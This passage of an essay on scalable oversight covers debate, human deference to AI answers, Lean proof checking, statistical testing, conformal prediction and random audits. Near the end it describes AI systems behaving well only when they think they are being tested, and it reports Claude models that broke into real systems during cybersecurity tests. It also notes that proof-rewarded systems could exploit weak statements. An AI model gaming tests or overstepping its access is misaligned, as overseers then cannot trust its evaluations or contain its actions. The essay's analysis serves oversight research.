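Another approach leaves people's biases alone and makes the questions they have to answer easier. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this by having two copies of an AI system argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever copy wins.

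Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, and her opponent Bob disagrees. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the receipts, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. She then splits that half, and so on. After ten steps only one receipt is left, and the judge reads it. If Alice's total is false, then at every step either at least one of her subtotals is false or they don't add up, so Bob can always follow the error down to a receipt.

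So a judge can check a calculation far too long to do alone, but the result depends on the judge's answer to one question. Having several judges vote helps if they misread receipts at random, but if they all misread a certain kind of receipt, Alice can hide her false figures in receipts of that kind. Irving has noted that systematic human bias can break the safety argument for debate whether or not training works. Using AI judges instead doesn't remove this risk, since they may share the debaters' errors.

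### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may choose any set of questions making up at most ε of the total. When the debate reaches one of these, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

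If people are wrong on at most an ε fraction of questions, Bob can choose exactly those questions and correct the answers. Alice then can't win with a false claim by exploiting human error. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever questions he chooses.

For example, let ε be 1%, and suppose Alice has three separate arguments for a true claim. Each depends on a different type of question, and each type makes up 0.4% of all questions. Bob can overrule two of the types, which total 0.8%, but not all three, which total 1.2%. So Alice wins with three arguments but would lose with two.

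Bob's set would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the human. The copy can be tested on a random sample of questions to check that it stays within its limit. But it would have to work out a lot in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and he is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

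### A fraction of which questions?

The limit ε is a share of some collection of questions, and the result depends on which collection is used. Suppose 2% of the questions people ordinarily face are of an unusual type, and people get half of those wrong and all the others right. Their overall error rate is 1%. If the debaters choose questions so that 80% of those they put to the judge are of the unusual type, people will get 40% of the questions in the debate wrong.

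Irving therefore concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. We could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in the debate, which we can observe by watching trained debaters. But the assumption that people are rarely wrong may be false for those questions.

Measuring ε on ordinary questions makes the assumption more plausible, though we may not know exactly what the ordinary mix is. It also means that with ε at 2%, Bob could overrule every answer of the unusual type, right or wrong, and Alice couldn't establish anything that depended on them. The protocol would then be safe but of little use for new kinds of question, which are probably where we most need a superhuman system.

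Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, makes a similar point with computer programs. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops, and the judge is an oracle that answers such questions. Only a tiny fraction of all possible answers are relevant to this program, and Bob can overrule all of those. Alice therefore loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

Dai also asks how anyone could choose ε. Many of the questions we would want people to answer have no correct answer on record, so we can't measure how often people get them wrong.

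Irving gives two answers. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time will be more accurate than an ordinary judge, so comparing their judgments gives some information about ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it slightly. He admits the second option "isn't amazing".

Dai's objection seems to stand. The first answer reveals mistakes that more effort would correct, but not those that careful experts share. In the second, developers choose ε by how much caution they can tolerate, and people's real error rate could be higher than ε. Irving's reply also doesn't address the program example. But his proposal makes the assumption explicit, and researchers can test it where experts can settle the answers.

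Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single error rate is too crude. A tired or rushed judge makes mostly random mistakes, while a manipulated one makes predictable mistakes in a particular direction. A debater that has learned what persuades people could cause a judge who was making the first kind of mistake to make the second.

### Debate with human judges

Most experiments on debate have used questions about short stories. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters have and can show verified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an experiment with debaters from New York University's debate team. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and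 their confidence matched their accuracy better.

Later studies with AI debaters also favoured debate, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. But researchers at Google DeepMind found no clear benefit when weaker AI models judged debates on tasks with no text to quote from, such as science questions.

The comparison with consultancy leaves out an important human bias. In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so the judge has no reason to defer. But real overseers usually know that a system is right more often than they are. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 people in this more realistic position, using 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time",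 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the participants on 74%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant who accepted a wrong medical answer wrote that nothing had specifically disputed it, so the AI must be correct.

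Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer, and they scored 73%. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers included a very simple form of debate. People who could question an older model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. This was a single exchange, so it is weak evidence about full debates in which each side can reply.

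Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. They suggest that on factual questions, participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows them. Together they score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. Once a better model correctly answers every question the person can, the same strategy scores no higher than the model alone, and the person no longer catches any errors.

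Hiding the system's answer from the judges might help, but it won't always work. If the judges must decide whether a powerful system is telling the truth when it claims to be safe, they already know its answer, and they may have seen it be right about nearly everything else.

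## Which checks work without knowing the system's biases?

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work by hand, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 in a minute. The check doesn't depend on who found the numbers, or how. If a system's answers can be checked this way, an overseer doesn't need to understand the system to accept them, however much more capable it is.

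### Proof checking

A formal proof makes mathematics checkable in a similar way. It spells out every step in enough detail for a computer program, called a proof assistant, to test it against the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its kernel, the part that does the checking, is small. Programmers have written several kernels independently, and disagreements between them reveal bugs that one kernel alone would miss (Lean, 2026). As long as the kernel is correct, it won't accept a false theorem, whatever mistakes the proof contains.

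Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour for most research. Hales says that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to formalise. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that when Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before one asked about a step that turned out to be a critical gap.

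The agents' proof is 13 million lines long, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts of the agents making mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false intermediate statement, and another found a counterexample. That evening, an agent realised it had approved a different false statement because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Catching these errors saved time, but the final result didn't depend on it, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

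The agents' platform had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that any others it relied on were correct. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt them all as a single project, which fails unless the whole proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms. The team also ran an independently written kernel and a tool called a comparator. De Moura explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a comparator starts from a file with gaps. The gaps might be for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, which a solver could fill with 38 and a short calculation. The comparator confirms that the solver has answered the original question rather than an altered one.

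Formal proofs also let outsiders check new results quickly. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and the usual algorithm needs about N log N operations for N samples. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that if each operation is a weighted sum of two numbers, about N√(log N) operations are enough and no method can do substantially better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger rebuilt the formal proof within a day, in about four hours on one Apple computer, without needing to follow the argument. The blogger tested the check the same way, by replacing the square root in the statement with a cube root, and the check correctly rejected the altered statement.

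Formalising old proofs can expose errors that experts have missed. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and mathematicians needed about 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these groups is complete. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof that dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under its staff's direction. Most of the errors the agents found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues,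 takes another route around the flaw. A wrong step stops the check wherever it occurs, so nobody had to guess where the flaw was.

### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally lets a, b and c be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it, and someone would notice the mistake.

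A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defines "safe program" so strictly that no program qualifies, then "every safe program protects your data" is true, and a proof of it will pass every check. A system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such mistakes.

Checking the statement can take a minute or several months. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and powers, so errors in the definitions the agents introduced along the way could not weaken it. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family.

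Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against an error that left a real group off the list, because "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false. It is weaker evidence against an error that only added an entry, because the claim would still be true.

People can also misunderstand which theorem the computer checked. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The Fourier transform theorem counts arithmetic operations and ignores the time a computer spends moving data, which often matters more. Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples.

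A formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that they don't correspond. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes. This is a problem for a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the formal proof, provided that the formal statement is right.

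In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof, and that a flood of unread proofs will exhaust the attention this requires. They are right that a checked proof doesn't by itself give anyone understanding. But the social process they defend can miss errors, as it did when the flawed proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was published.

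The kernel can be wrong too. A July 2026 release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could have let someone pass off a false theorem as proved. The independent kernel that Anthropic later used did not have this bug. Two kernels could still share a mistake, but because they follow one precise set of rules, there is less room for that than when two AI systems judge a vague question.

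Proof checking also works for some software. *Lean*, by the language's creator, de Moura (2026), describes an AI system that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its goal is easy to state exactly: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. Most questions can't be stated that exactly. For example, nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a drug to be safe for a particular patient. Someone could prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the patient, but would still need evidence that the model fits.

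### Testing on unseen cases

When a system's answers can't be proved correct, an overseer can test it on cases it has not seen. If the system fails on a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher failure rate, the system is even less likely to pass every test.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The 95% means that the method for calculating such bounds gives one that is too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would depend on a prior. With no failures in n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises it to about 0.16%.

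The calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works. The new test cases had no influence on the choice of system, so the bound is the same for an enormous network as for a rule with one adjustable number. A perfect score on the training data would not support the same conclusion, because the system was selected to fit those data, and a large network can fit even random labels.

Choosing a system by its test results undermines the bound. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 3,000 fresh cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one version shows none is over 99%. If the company releases that version and reports only its test result, customers will think it is safer than the rest. The company should test the chosen version again on new cases.

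The overseer must also recognise failures. If the overseer notices only a random half of them, the same 3,000 tests support a bound of only 0.2%. If the overseer never notices a certain kind of failure, just as the auditors always miss one type of forged invoice, the tests give no bound on failures of that kind.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorems allow this

Suppose a system has to classify a million mushrooms in a warehouse. If we draw 3,000 of them at random, its error rate on the sample will probably be close to its error rate on the whole warehouse. This holds whatever pattern the errors follow, because the pattern doesn't affect which mushrooms we draw.

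This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, which rules out a learner that does well in every possible world. A test only measures how well a particular system does in the world where we test it. If separate coin flips decided which mushrooms were poisonous, the system would misclassify about half of them, and the test would show this within a few draws.

However, the test cases and the later cases must be independent draws from the same source. Choosing test cases at random ensures this for a warehouse that is already full, but not for next year's mushrooms, which may come from a different forest. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the shared source a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, so Hume's problem remains for anyone who uses a test to predict the future.

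### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A low average failure rate can hide a type of case that the system always gets wrong. If that type occurs once in 100,000 cases, the chance that it appears in 3,000 tests is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%. A system with only this fault would therefore pass all 3,000 tests about 97% of the time.

The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, since the system's true failure rate is only 0.001%. But if people ask it ten million questions a day, it will fail on about a hundred of them. That hardly matters for film recommendations, but it could be unacceptable for drug doses. An overseer would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including the type of question it fails on at least once. A few deliberate tests of that type would reveal the problem, but the overseer would first have to suspect it.

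### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's single answers into ranges that contain the truth at a chosen average rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, which works with any predictor.

Suppose a program forecasts how many days each patient will spend in hospital, and we want ranges that contain the actual number 90% of the time. We take 99 past patients whose records were not used to build the program, and sort its errors on them from smallest to largest, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. If the 90th smallest error is four days, we report each new forecast as a range from four days below it to four days above.

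This works because, if all 100 patients come from the same source, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than four days. The guarantee holds however the program makes its forecasts, but a bad program's ranges will be wider.

The 90% is an average over both new patients and possible sets of past patients. With one particular set of 99 past patients, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and a larger set reduces this difference.

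The 90% guarantee is also an average over different kinds of patient. If one patient in ten develops complications, the ranges could be wrong for all of those patients and right for everyone else, and still be right 90% of the time. A doctor would prefer a 90% guarantee for the particular patient being treated.

*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. Suppose patients' measurements vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike. Patients who closely resemble the next patient might respond quite differently from everybody else. If there are few enough of them, the past data almost certainly include none, and the method will give the same range whether or not they exist. To guarantee coverage in either case,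 the range has to include every response these patients might have. Since they could respond in any way, the range has to be infinitely wide.

Weaker guarantees also require wide ranges. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of patients. We could get this by demanding 99.9% coverage overall. The ranges would then miss one patient in a thousand, and even if all the misses fell in one group of 1%, they would affect only a tenth of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees 90% coverage in every such group needs ranges at least as wide, on average, as 99.9% overall coverage requires.

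An overseer can do better for groups named in advance. If the hospital knows complications are a problem, it can collect past cases with complications and calculate a separate range for them. But this uses knowledge of where the program's errors differ, which the general method doesn't need.

### When use differs from testing

A test still gives some protection after conditions change if only the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital starts treating older patients. Suppose the failure rate was at most 0.1%, and no type of case becomes more than 20 times as common. The failure rate then can't exceed 20 × 0.1% = 2%, because the types that cause failures are at most 20 times as common as before. This argument doesn't cover types of case that never occurred before, or changes in the right answers, such as shorter stays after the hospital adopts a new drug.

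Attackers can make a rare type of case common by choosing inputs that cause failures. KataGo could win thousands of ordinary games and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that knew how to exploit its weakness with rings of stones. A random test therefore bounds the rate of accidents but not the rate of successful attacks. An overseer can hire people to attack the system, but if they find nothing, they may just not have been skilled enough.

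A system may also behave well only when it thinks it is being tested, in which case a perfect test record is no evidence of how it will behave in use. Or it may mistake real life for a simulation and do things there that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

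One remedy is to sample from real use. After the system answers, the overseer picks some of its answers at random and checks them thoroughly. If the system can't tell which answers the overseer will pick, it can't behave better on those. If 3,000 checked answers contain no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to all the answers from the period sampled.

An audit doesn't cover the following month, when the system may meet new conditions or an opportunity it has been waiting for. It also finds failures only after the system has answered, which is too late if people have already acted on the answer and can't undo the harm. When a decision could cause such harm, they would have to wait for the audit's result before acting.

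The table compares these checks with three from earlier sections: regret guarantees, consistency checks and debate.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The kernel is right, and the statement means what people intended | Mathematics and software with an exact specification |
| Test on unseen cases | An upper bound on the average failure rate, at a stated confidence | Test cases and later cases are independent draws from one source, a judge recognises failures, and nobody chose the system by this test | Repeated tasks where people can recognise failures |
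| Conformal prediction | Ranges that contain the truth at a chosen average rate | Past and new cases come from one source, and the past outcomes are known | Forecasts and classifications |
| Random audit of real use | An upper bound on the failure rate during the audited period, at a stated confidence | The system can't tell which answers the overseer will pick, and a judge recognises failures | Decisions that people can delay or reverse |
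| Regret guarantee | Average performance close to that of the best rival in a pool | The learner sees the rivals' predictions and the outcomes | Long series of predictions |
| Consistency check | At least one of several conflicting answers is wrong | The answers really can't all be true | Questions with logical connections |
| Debate | A false claim loses if the opponent can trace it to a step the judge can check | The opponent is capable, and the judge is right about that step | Arguments that divide into small steps |
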